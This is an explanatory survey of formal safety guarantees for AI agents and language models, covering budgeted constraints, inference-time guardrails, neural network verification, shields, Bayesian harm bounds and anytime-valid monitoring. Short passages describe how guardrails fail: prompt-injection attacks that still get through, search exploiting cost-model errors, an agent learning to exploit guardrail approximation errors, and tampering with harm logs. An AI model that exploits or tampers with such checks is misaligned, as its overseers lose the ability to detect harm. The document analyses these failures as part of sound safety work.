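In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list seven constraints from safe reinforcement learning and work out which can be rewritten as others. Two constraints are equivalent in this sense if exactly the same policies satisfy both. The table leaves out discounting.

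| Constraint | Condition | Can be rewritten as |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[total cost] ≤ *d* | Expected cost per step |
| Expected unsafe steps | E[number of unsafe steps] ≤ *d* | Expected total |
| Chance of any unsafe step | P(any step is unsafe) ≤ ε | None of the others |
| Expected cost per step | E[*c*ₕ] ≤ *d*ₕ for every *h* | Most general of the expected-cost limits |
| Almost-sure total | P(total cost ≤ *d*) = 1 | Almost-sure step, changing limit |
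| Almost-sure step, fixed limit | P(*c*ₕ ≤ *d*) = 1 for every *h* | Almost-sure step, changing limit |
| Almost-sure step, changing limit | P(*c*ₕ ≤ *d*ₕ) = 1 for every *h* | Most general of the almost-sure limits |

The chance constraint has only the cautious substitute described earlier, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps to ε.

The map doesn't link the expected-cost limits to the almost-sure ones. If the total cost almost surely stays within a limit, its average does too, but the reverse isn't always true. The two kinds of limit are equivalent when the limit is zero and costs can't be negative, as in the rectified version of Safe RLHF.

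### Carrying the remaining budget

To turn a limit on the total into a limit on each step, the agent keeps track of how much of the budget is left:

> new budget = old budget − cost of the step

Suppose the budget is 10 and costs can't be negative. The first action costs 4, which leaves 6, and the second costs 3, which leaves 3. The third would cost 5, so the agent must refuse it, even though it would have been within budget at the start. If the agent can't predict costs exactly, it must refuse any action that could cost more than 3.

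Safety at every step requires checking each action before the agent takes it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents whose input text states their remaining budget of steps, tokens or tool calls, and whose training rewards depend on how much they use. This encourages agents to use less, but it doesn't block actions that would exceed the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes a method that converts the remaining budget and number of steps into a limit on the next action, and replaces actions that exceed it.

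Refusing actions that would exceed the remaining budget isn't enough if the agent can reach a point where every action would exceed it. If the agent has 3 left and every action uses at least 5, it can't continue safely. So it has to plan ahead, treating the remaining budget as part of its state, just like the contents of the mailbox. "Two emails left to send, budget 6" and "two emails left to send, budget 3" are then different states, and the best action can differ between them.

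A method can track a budget and still limit only an average. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) removes actions whose expected future cost exceeds the remaining budget, but its theorem limits only the expected total cost. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a budget for departing from a safer model. These budgets add up to a limit for the whole text, but the limit applies to the average departure over possible texts, so it doesn't rule out any particular text.

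### Why a policy has to remember what it has spent

McMahan and Zhu use a two-step task to show what goes wrong when a policy ignores past costs. The budget is 10. The first step costs either 10 or 0, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can take a job that earns 100 points and costs 10, or do nothing.

An agent that remembers the first cost takes the job only if that cost was 0. Its total cost never exceeds 10, and it earns 50 points on average. An agent that forgets the first cost has to take the job with the same probability whatever that cost was. Any probability above zero would sometimes bring its total cost to 20, so it must never take the job and earns nothing.

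A limit on the average permits overspending. The first step costs 5 on average, so the agent can take the job half the time and still spend 10 on average. It then spends 20 in a quarter of episodes. If the first step instead costs 500 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, its average is still 5, but the same policy spends 510 in 0.5% of episodes. The excess can grow without limit if the first cost becomes larger and rarer while its average stays at 5.

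McMahan and Zhu make this larger first cost unavoidable, so no policy could stay within 10. Their point still holds if the first step is an optional job that also earns 100 points. A policy with a limit on the average would take the job, while one with an anytime constraint would skip it.

A chance constraint of 1% permits even more, letting the agent take both jobs every time, because the total cost exceeds 10 only when the first job turns out to be expensive. The constraint would still hold if the job then cost 5 million instead of 500. Once the agent has exceeded the budget, the constraint also gives it no reason to limit further spending, since that doesn't make the episode count as any worse.

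Lowering such a policy's limit can keep it safe, but can also reduce what it earns. In the original task, the average-cost policy stays within 10 only if its limit drops to 5. It then never takes the job and earns 0, while the agent that remembers earns 50.

With a chance constraint, the repair fails completely. Suppose the first step costs 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, and the company lowers the limit from 10 to 9. If the first step costs 10, the episode already counts as a violation, so the agent takes the job and spends 20, twice the original limit. If the first step costs nothing, the agent turns the job down because it would break the limit of 9, even though the original limit would have allowed it.

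### Why the exact problem is hard

In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. This becomes a task for an agent if each step offers one item. Taking the item earns its value and uses up capacity equal to its weight, and leaving it does neither. The best policy under an anytime constraint on total weight then picks the most valuable set that fits.

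The knapsack problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and finding one would prove that P equals NP. Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is therefore NP-hard too, even in a deterministic problem with one state and two actions. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, because for any randomised policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and never reaches a higher running total. But under a limit on average cost, the best policy may need to choose at random, as in the earlier example of sending a whole folder or checking each file.

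With two budgets, perhaps one for client records and one for salary records, even finding a policy that meets both limits is NP-hard. In the proof, each step has a fixed amount that the agent must count against one budget or the other, and each budget equals half the total. Meeting both limits therefore means dividing the amounts into two groups with equal sums, which is another NP-hard problem.

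These results describe the worst case. McMahan and Zhu also give an exact method that lists every combination of state and total cost so far that the agent can reach safely, then solves the result as an ordinary planning problem. This is easy if costs are non-negative whole numbers and the budget is 10, because there are only 11 possible totals. But the number of totals can double with every step if costs have many decimal places. The exact method took about a minute on a task with 15 steps.

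For larger tasks, McMahan and Zhu round costs down. Suppose the budget is 10, the task has 50 steps and the company can accept a total up to 11. Rounding every cost down to a multiple of 0.02 hides less than 0.02 per step, so less than 1 in total. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that obeys the exact limit. The method is efficient if there are only a few budgets and no single step can cost vastly more than the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that some restriction on the largest cost is unavoidable.

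A company that can't accept 11 can run the same method with a budget of 9, which keeps the true total within 10. Lowering the budget works here because the agent still remembers what it has spent. But the agent is then guaranteed only to match the earnings of the best policy for a budget of 9, and that policy can't take a valuable job that costs 9.5. In tests on random knapsack tasks of up to 50 steps, the strict version earned nearly as much as the relaxed one. The relaxed version took about 2 seconds on a 100-step task.

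### When the agent has to learn the costs

An agent that doesn't know the safety cost of its actions can't be sure of staying within a budget. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates each action's cost and adds a margin for error. The agent may take an action only if the total is within the current limit.

If no action qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop and returns to its starting state. It receives a penalty so that it learns to avoid the action that led to the stop. The method resembles a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. The method works only if the agent can always stop safely, which may be true of an office agent but not of an aircraft in flight.

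The margins are large enough with probability at least 1 − δ, so an agent that learns its costs this way has a high-probability guarantee, even though the constraint is written as holding "with probability 1".

### Budgets for language models

A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so any harmful text has some chance of appearing. Training can make that chance tiny but not zero. To meet an almost-sure limit, which must hold with probability one, a developer has to block some outputs completely while the model is generating text.

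*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the remaining-budget idea to this problem. A cost model scores the text as it grows, and the paper's system, InferenceGuard, subtracts each score from the budget for that response. In the theory, going over budget carries an infinite penalty, so any policy with a positive probability of doing so has an infinite expected penalty. If the best policy's expected penalty is finite, that policy therefore stays within budget with probability 1. This applies to every response, whereas Safe RLHF limits an average over responses.

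The theorem holds only if a policy with a finite penalty exists. It also assumes that costs can't be negative, so a response that goes over budget can't come back under it later.

The working system replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches for text that stays within budget:

1. The language model writes 128 possible continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. The system gives a large penalty to those that have run out of budget. In one version, a small network called a critic also predicts which ones will run out later.
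3. If none is acceptable, the system tries once more, avoiding the tokens that failed.
4. It keeps the best quarter and continues from there.

If the second attempt also fails, the system continues with what it has, so it can return an over-budget response. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the working system. The paper also explains "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is weaker than the probability of exactly 1 in its theorem.

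Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B, which did, on prompts from a safety dataset, with a budget of 10 per response. The table compares InferenceGuard (with the critic) with two alternatives: one that generates 500 responses and picks the best after subtracting a penalty for harm, and one that uses the cost model to choose each token.

| Model | Method | Within budget | Average cost | Helpfulness score | Seconds per response |
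|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 29.47% | 1.33 | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500 with penalty | 54.01% | −1.44 | 5.51 | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard | 91.04% | −1.01 | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B | None | 75.89% | −2.89 | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B | Token by token | 98.4% | −3.27 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Beaver-7B | InferenceGuard | 100% | −2.94 | 10.27 | 39 |

On Alpaca-7B, picking the best of 500 responses gave a lower average cost than InferenceGuard but kept far fewer responses within budget, so average cost again ranks the methods in the wrong order. InferenceGuard improved helpfulness for both models but took about 65 times as long as plain Alpaca-7B and 33 times as long as plain Beaver-7B. The negative averages show that the cost model gives negative scores, which the theorem rules out. The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so the 100% means that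 this model scored every response within budget. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

### Claim by claim and action by action

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, October 2026) applied a related idea to whole statements. A guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, checks each statement as the language model completes it. If the guardrail flags a statement, the language model goes back and writes it again. At the strictest setting, the system outputs only text that the guardrail accepts.

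The accompanying theorem requires that at least one acceptable response exists. That may not be enough in practice, because an acceptable opening can lead to a point where every continuation is unacceptable, and the method goes back only one statement at a time. When it gets stuck, it disturbs the language model's internal state to produce more varied text. The theorem does not account for this step. Kang and colleagues also use a sample of responses to calculate an upper limit on risk, which they measure by the guardrail's own scores. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ.

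*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets one risk budget for all the steps of an agent's task. Fixed rules and a language model score each proposed action, for example by checking whether it would send secrets to an outside address. The system samples several possible outcomes of the action and averages the worst ones, giving the most weight to the very worst. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and asks for another. After about three failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the task.

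This reduced successful attacks, but many still succeeded. When attackers put malicious instructions in the user's request, the average success rate across four language models fell from 76.89% to 45.15%. On AgentDojo, another test of tool-using agents, the rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 6.78% to 1.36%, and the agent remained about as useful as before. The budget rule is strict, but it relies on estimated costs, so an attack passes if its estimated cost is low.

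### What "every" leaves out

An almost-sure limit covers every episode that the assumed model allows, but only the harms that the cost function scores. Suppose the office agent's cost function assigns a cost only to salary figures in outgoing mail. If the agent writes that Maria earns twice as much as Tom, and the recipient knows what Tom earns, the email reveals her salary but its cost is zero. The agent could do this in every task without using any of its budget.

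Searching for low-cost text can make a cost model's mistakes matter more. Suppose that, on a difficult prompt, all 128 continuations are harmful and the cost model wrongly accepts each with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%, and the search will then choose a wrongly accepted continuation over those the model correctly rejected.

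A cost model can also make the opposite mistake and score a harmless reply as unsafe, as the Safe RLHF cost model did with the reply about the locksmith. That model comes from the same project as the one in InferenceGuard. Under a strict budget, such errors lead to refusals or evasive answers, which make the system less useful.

### Refusals, and limits that no policy can meet

An agent that refuses every request leaks nothing, so it meets all of these limits. A company that receives an almost-sure guarantee should therefore ask how many tasks the agent completes. The token-by-token method in the table kept 98.4% of Beaver-7B's responses within budget, but the helpfulness score fell almost to zero. Many of the answers were very short, and some of the published examples are barely readable. Pan and colleagues also found that smaller budgets blocked more attacks but more harmless actions too.

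Many of these methods assume that an acceptable option exists. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which blocks tokens with a low estimated safety value, assumes that at least one token always remains. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) conditions its guarantees on the agent having a safe action or a workable fallback. A chatbot can usually fall back on a fixed refusal, but an agent that has already moved half of a client's files may have no harmless way to stop.

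An almost-sure limit sometimes rules out all useful work. Suppose the mail system has a one-in-a-billion chance of delivering any message to the wrong person. If the limit is zero leaks with probability 1, the office agent can never send a confidential document, even to the right person. If it sent one in each of its 365,000 tasks a year, the expected number of misdeliveries would be 0.000365 a year. A chance constraint that limits the probability of a leak to one in a million per task would allow this. The company could claim zero leaks with probability 1 and still let the agent send confidential documents only if it left misdelivery out of the model, which wouldn't make misdelivery any less likely.

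## Proved for every input: formal verification and runtime bounds

A proof of safety covers every input in a stated set, including those too rare to turn up in a test and those an attacker designed. The proof relies on a specification of what counts as safe and on a model of how the world responds.

Suppose the company puts a gateway, a short ordinary program, between the office agent and the mail system. Engineers prove that the gateway never forwards a file marked confidential to an address that isn't on an approved list. The input set is every message the agent could hand over, so the proof holds whatever the agent has read and whoever has tried to trick it. The proof assumes that the mail system delivers only to the address given. But if someone forgot to mark a salary file confidential, or the agent retypes the figures into the body of an email, the gateway lets the figures through.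 The proof is still correct, because it covers only files that are marked.

### Pushing a set of inputs through a network

Engineers can reason about a gateway's code line by line. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, so verification tools work on the arithmetic. Suppose a tiny network decides which drafts to hold back. Its input is a single number *x* that describes the draft, and it has two neurons, *a* and *b*:

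> *a* = max(0, *x*)
>
> *b* = max(0, *x* − 1)
>
> score = *a* − 2*b*

The network holds a draft back if the score is above zero. One test draft, which contains a leak, has *x* = 1 and a score of 1, so the network catches it. The company wants to know whether a small change to the draft, meaning one that leaves *x* anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4, could let it through.

The verifier runs the whole range through the network at once and finds that *a* lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and *b* between 0 and 0.4. Combining the lowest *a* with the highest *b* gives a score of −0.2, so the verifier can't yet rule out a miss. But these two values never occur together, because *a* is lowest at one end of the range and *b* is highest at the other. The verifier therefore splits the range at 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below 1, *b* is zero and the score is at least 0.6. Above 1, *a* is at least 1 and *b*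 is at most 0.4, so the score is at least 0.2. The score is positive in both parts, so the network catches every draft in the range.

This proof covers infinitely many values of *x*, but only those near the test draft. At *x* = 2.5 the score is −0.5, and the leak gets out. Covering another draft requires another proof, and most possible drafts may lie outside every region that anyone has checked.

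The best current tools use tighter bounds than these and split the problem many times, until they settle every case or run out of time. An annual competition compares them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 13 tools and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winning tool proved all 18 properties set for it. Each property covered changes to a single image, and some allowed only one pixel to change. The two image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind language models, had at most 76,000 parameters.

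Proofs about regions of inputs can be combined into a statistic. One classifier labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier also proved that the label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6%. The 66.0% is a share of sampled images, so applying it to new images requires the same assumptions as any other test result.

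Nearby inputs are harder to define for text. One set of problems used sentences that a language model had turned into lists of 30 numbers. Researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The verifier had to show that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any real sentence. A rewording that the researchers never tried may fall outside the box, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

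Verifiers have bugs too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so the network that runs can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof.

### Blocking actions that could leave the safe set

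A few problems in the competition cover every state a system can be in, within fixed bounds. They involve control tasks described by two to six numbers. For each, the verifier must determine whether a system in a certain safe set will always be in that set at the next step too. If so, a system that starts in the set never leaves. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools settled all 12 of these problems, proving six and refuting six.

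A shield uses the same idea to filter an agent's actions. Suppose the mail server empties an outgoing folder at unpredictable times. A contract in that folder hasn't leaked yet, and the agent can try to take it out again, but the server may send it first. Designers find such traps by working backwards:

1. Start with the states in which a leak has happened.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, some response from the world could lead to a state already on the list.
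3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The remaining states form the safe set. In each one, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the set however the world responds, and the shield allows only such actions. "Contract in the outgoing folder" goes on the list in the first round, so the shield stops the agent from putting the contract there. This is stricter than enforcing an almost-sure constraint, because it also covers any responses in the model that have probability zero.

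The proof covers the shield and the world model, not the policy, so the company can replace the language model without redoing the proof. The world model has to list every way the world might respond and still be small enough to search. Nobody can list every possible mailbox, so a practical model might record only whether a file is marked and whether the recipient is outside the company.

A probabilistic shield allows some risk. It calculates the chance of harm if the agent takes an action and then behaves as safely as possible, and blocks the action if that chance exceeds a limit. Suppose the server has a one in 10,000 chance of sending the contract before the agent can remove it. With a limit of one in 1,000, the shield allows the move. An agent that made this move in each of its 365,000 tasks a year would leak 36.5 contracts on average, and the shield would never block the move, because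 it evaluates each action separately.

### A bound on harm for each proposed action

Both shields need a correct model, and the probabilistic one also needs correct probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the risk of an action when nobody knows which model is right. Its guardrail keeps many hypotheses about the world and weights each by its posterior probability, which depends on how plausible the hypothesis was at the start and how well it has predicted the data since.

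Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members vote, the majority can overrule that member. The most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is never too low, but following it could block almost every action. The guardrail therefore searches for the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible.

Suppose the office agent wants to send a contract to an unfamiliar address, and the guardrail has four hypotheses:

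| The address belongs to | Weight | Chance of a leak | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| An internal mailing list | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| A list that includes contractors | 4.9% | 30% | 1.47% |
| A competitor | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

The weighted average risk is the sum of the last column, about 1.9%. If the third hypothesis is true, this is far too low.

The first theorem is for independent data, where every observation comes from the same fixed distribution and none affects the others. The guardrail picks the hypothesis with the highest weight times chance, here the list with contractors, and uses its estimate of 30%. With probability 1, after some number of observations, the guardrail's estimate is never below the true risk. The hypotheses must be distinct and countable, and the true one must be among them with a starting weight above zero. The theorem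 doesn't give the number of observations needed, so the guarantee is asymptotic, and today's 30% could still be too low.

An agent's data usually aren't independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The second theorem allows for this and has no waiting period. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest risk any of them predicts. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low for any action.

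This works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues show that the weight of the true hypothesis has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. If δ is 5%, the true hypothesis has at least a 95% chance of always keeping at least a twentieth of its starting weight, which is enough to keep it on the list.

This guarantee requires more caution. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of one in 1,000, α must be below one in 20,000. All four hypotheses then stay on the list, and the estimated risk is 100%. The company doesn't know which hypothesis is true when it chooses α, so it needs a lower limit on the starting weight of any hypothesis that might be true. If none of the hypotheses is true, the theorem gives no guarantee.

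Bengio and colleagues tried this in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and a payoff above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The 1,024 hypotheses started with equal weights, so the theorem gives no assurance unless α is below 1 in 1,024. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also lost most of the reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

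Even a guardrail that was given the true hypothesis failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action. If all 25 actions carry that risk, the chance of an explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. For the office agent, a limit of one in a million per task again means a limit of one in 50 million for each of 50 actions. The guardrail would block an action if any hypothesis left on the list predicted a higher risk.

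The theorems also assume exact weights, which nobody can compute for a realistic set of hypotheses. In the blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio suggests that neural networks could approximate them, and that more computing power would improve the approximation. Correcting for the remaining errors is an open problem, and an agent might learn to exploit them by finding actions whose risk the network underestimates.

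The data may also record harm wrongly. The hypotheses "a leak happened" and "the log shows a leak" predict the same data as long as the log works, so no amount of such data can separate them. A small α keeps both on the list. If the specification also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its levels

Shields and the Bayesian guardrail both fit the framework of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which a verifier checks a system against a safety specification and a world model. The framework grades each of the three parts. These are the grades for the verifier:

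| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Results from improvised or standard tests |
| 3–5 | Randomised tests and automated searches for failures |
| 6–7 | Coverage of every input, if the search ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known rate of progress |
| 9 | A limit that the probability of failure can't exceed, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

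Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong. Levels 6 and 7 are asymptotic, so if a search stops after a month, no one knows how much it left unchecked. Level 9 includes both probability bounds and proofs that failure is impossible.

World models range from none, through learned simulators and expert-audited causal models, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. At the highest level, no world model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from plain language that an AI system interprets, through handwritten rules for narrow properties, to a complete account of what people want. A high grade for one part doesn't make up for a low grade in another. For example, a level 9 bound that relies on a learned simulator limits harm only in the simulator.

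### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics object that the physical world is too complicated for such proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells.

Defenders reply that the framework never guaranteed zero failures. The world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the policy is safe for *n* steps if the model is right throughout. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, a task with 50 steps is safe with probability at least 99.995%. But the office agent takes 18.25 million steps a year, so for a whole year the formula guarantees a probability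 of only about one in 84 million. The true probability may be much higher, since most modelling errors probably cause no leak. The one-in-a-million figure has to come from data or judgement, because the proof can't supply it.

Critics answer that bounds well above zero aren't much use for the worst harms. A 1% chance that a DNA synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen is unacceptable, especially if attackers are looking for the requests that make it fail. This objection is strong for open-ended harms but weaker for narrow devices. Engineers could prove, without modelling any biology, that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a fixed list, though they would need biology to decide what belongs on the list.

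The world model also doesn't have to predict everything. Designers can specify a set of possible behaviours for a person and require the proof to hold for all of them. The gateway proof, for example, assumes that employees may write anything to the agent. A larger set makes the proof more trustworthy but rules out a greater number of useful actions.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true of deliberate plans, but an office agent can leak a contract by accident without predicting anything well. The better reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and stating them in a world model at least lets others challenge them.

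The framework also recommends checking the written assumptions during use, with a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system when they disagree. This helps only if the disagreement appears before the harm. If the mail system starts delivering to wrong addresses, the monitor may not detect the problem until information has leaked.

### What cheaper proofs change

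In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* said that proofs about software were very costly because even simple properties required highly specialised work, and suggested that AI could do much of that work. By 2026, AI was doing similar work on a large scale in mathematics. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, under human direction, produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the new one is 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program called a kernel checks every step. The work also revealed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. Nine days later, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced the formalization of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

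AI also writes verification software. The runner-up in the 2026 neural network competition was a tool that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner.

Some of the new proofs are about software. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel had accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, because of a programming mistake. A second, independent checker had accepted it too, because of an unrelated mistake. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that by October, under close human supervision, Claude had written a new checker and proved it consistent. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent and doesn't cover the compiler that turns the checker into machine code. *Riemann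 con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people used this checker in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A proof about the company's gateway should therefore take much less work, but someone still has to write down what the gateway must do. Getting such a statement right is hard even in pure mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

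In mathematics, a wrong definition often makes a theorem false and so impossible to prove, which makes the successful proof good evidence that Axiom's definitions are right. A mistake in a safety specification often makes the proof easier instead. For example, if the company forgets that an agent can retype a salary figure, the gateway has less to prevent.

Translating ordinary language into formal language can also go wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. For a safety proof, it is more important that the formal statement matches what the company meant than that the formal argument follows the written one.

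### What people hear in "verified"

People often repeat the word "verified" without stating the input set, the specification or the model. For example, a tool verified properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but the proofs cover changes to at most 18 individual images. Someone who hears only that the tool verified properties of the network could easily conclude that the network is safe on all images.

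Readers can similarly lose track of the specification. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with code and estimates that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper may assume so. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

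A tool can report a property as "verified" without proving it. One tool in the 2026 competition reported that a property held if sampling and a search for extreme outputs found no violation. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong even if the software works as intended. Two other tools included methods that give only probabilistic guarantees.

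Leaving out the model can do the most damage. A customer told only that the office agent's mail is "formally verified" may stop reading what it sends. The proof then no longer applies if the engineers' model assumed that an employee reads every outgoing message.

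## Monitoring a deployed system with bounds that hold at every look

Evidence gathered before deployment can miss problems that arise afterwards. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) describes a hospital that tests a rule for granting doctors temporary permission to export records. In one version, every permission expires before the next shift. In the other, a separate program keeps renewing some permissions, and records leak. Both versions produce the same test results, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart. The company with the office agent therefore has to keep counting leaks after deployment, and what it can conclude depends on how often it looks at the count.

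### Why repeated looks weaken an ordinary bound

An ordinary 95% upper bound on the leak rate is valid for one look at a sample whose size was chosen in advance. Suppose the company tests a new version of the agent, recalculates the bound every evening, and launches on the first evening the bound falls below its limit. Each evening's bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low. But the company keeps testing after an unlucky day and stops after a lucky one, so its chance of launching an agent that exceeds the limit can be well above 5%. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, describe teams that do this, watching a reliability dashboard and shipping when the number looks good enough.

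The size of the effect is well known from medical trials. If two treatments are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference. According to Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, five looks at the accumulating data raise that chance to 14%, ten looks to 19% and 1,000 looks to 53%. With unlimited looks, it reaches 100%. (The guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives 19% for five looks, but that is Pocock's figure for ten.)

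These figures are for normally distributed results and count errors in both directions, so only about half of the errors would make a system look better than it is. For yes-or-no outcomes such as leaks, the error rate is inflated less at first. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives error rates of 5.5% for ten looks and 22.7% for a hundred.

Pocock's remedy is a stricter threshold for each look, such as 1.06% for ten looks. This works if the researchers decide in advance how many times they will look. But the office agent may run for years, and someone looks every time they open the dashboard, so the number of looks isn't known in advance.

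### Betting against the claim that the agent is safe

Another method allows any number of looks. Suppose the company wants an alarm if the leak rate exceeds 0.1%. (This ε is much looser than one in a million, which keeps the numbers in the example small.) A sceptic starts with a score of 1 and bets it on each task in turn. The bet compares the permitted rate of 0.1% with a worse rate that the sceptic suspects, here 0.5%, and the score changes as follows:

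> after a leak: multiply by 0.005 / 0.001 = 5
>
> after a task with no leak: multiply by 0.995 / 0.999 ≈ 0.996

If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995 / 0.999) = 0.005 + 0.995 = 1. If the true rate is lower, the average is below 1. So the score can't grow on average if the agent is within the limit. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) calls scores of this kind e-processes and treats a high score as evidence against the claim.

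In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on how often such a score can get high by luck. If the agent is within the limit, then

> P(the score ever reaches 20) ≤ 1/20

To see why, imagine that the sceptic stops betting once the score reaches 20. The average final score is still at most 1, because no stopping rule can make this game profitable. Scores are never negative, so by Markov's inequality at most 5% of runs can reach 20.

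The company can therefore raise the alarm when the score reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm, δ, is at most 5% over the agent's whole deployment, however often anyone checks the score.

Two leaks multiply the score by 25, and each task without a leak lowers it slightly. After two leaks and 55 tasks without one, the score is still just above 20, so two leaks within the first 57 tasks trigger the alarm. If the second leak comes later, it takes a third leak within the first 459 tasks or a fourth within the first 861 to trigger the alarm. If the agent leaks in 0.5% of tasks, the alarm comes after 740 to 1,140 tasks on average, or about a day. By then the agent has typically leaked four to six times.

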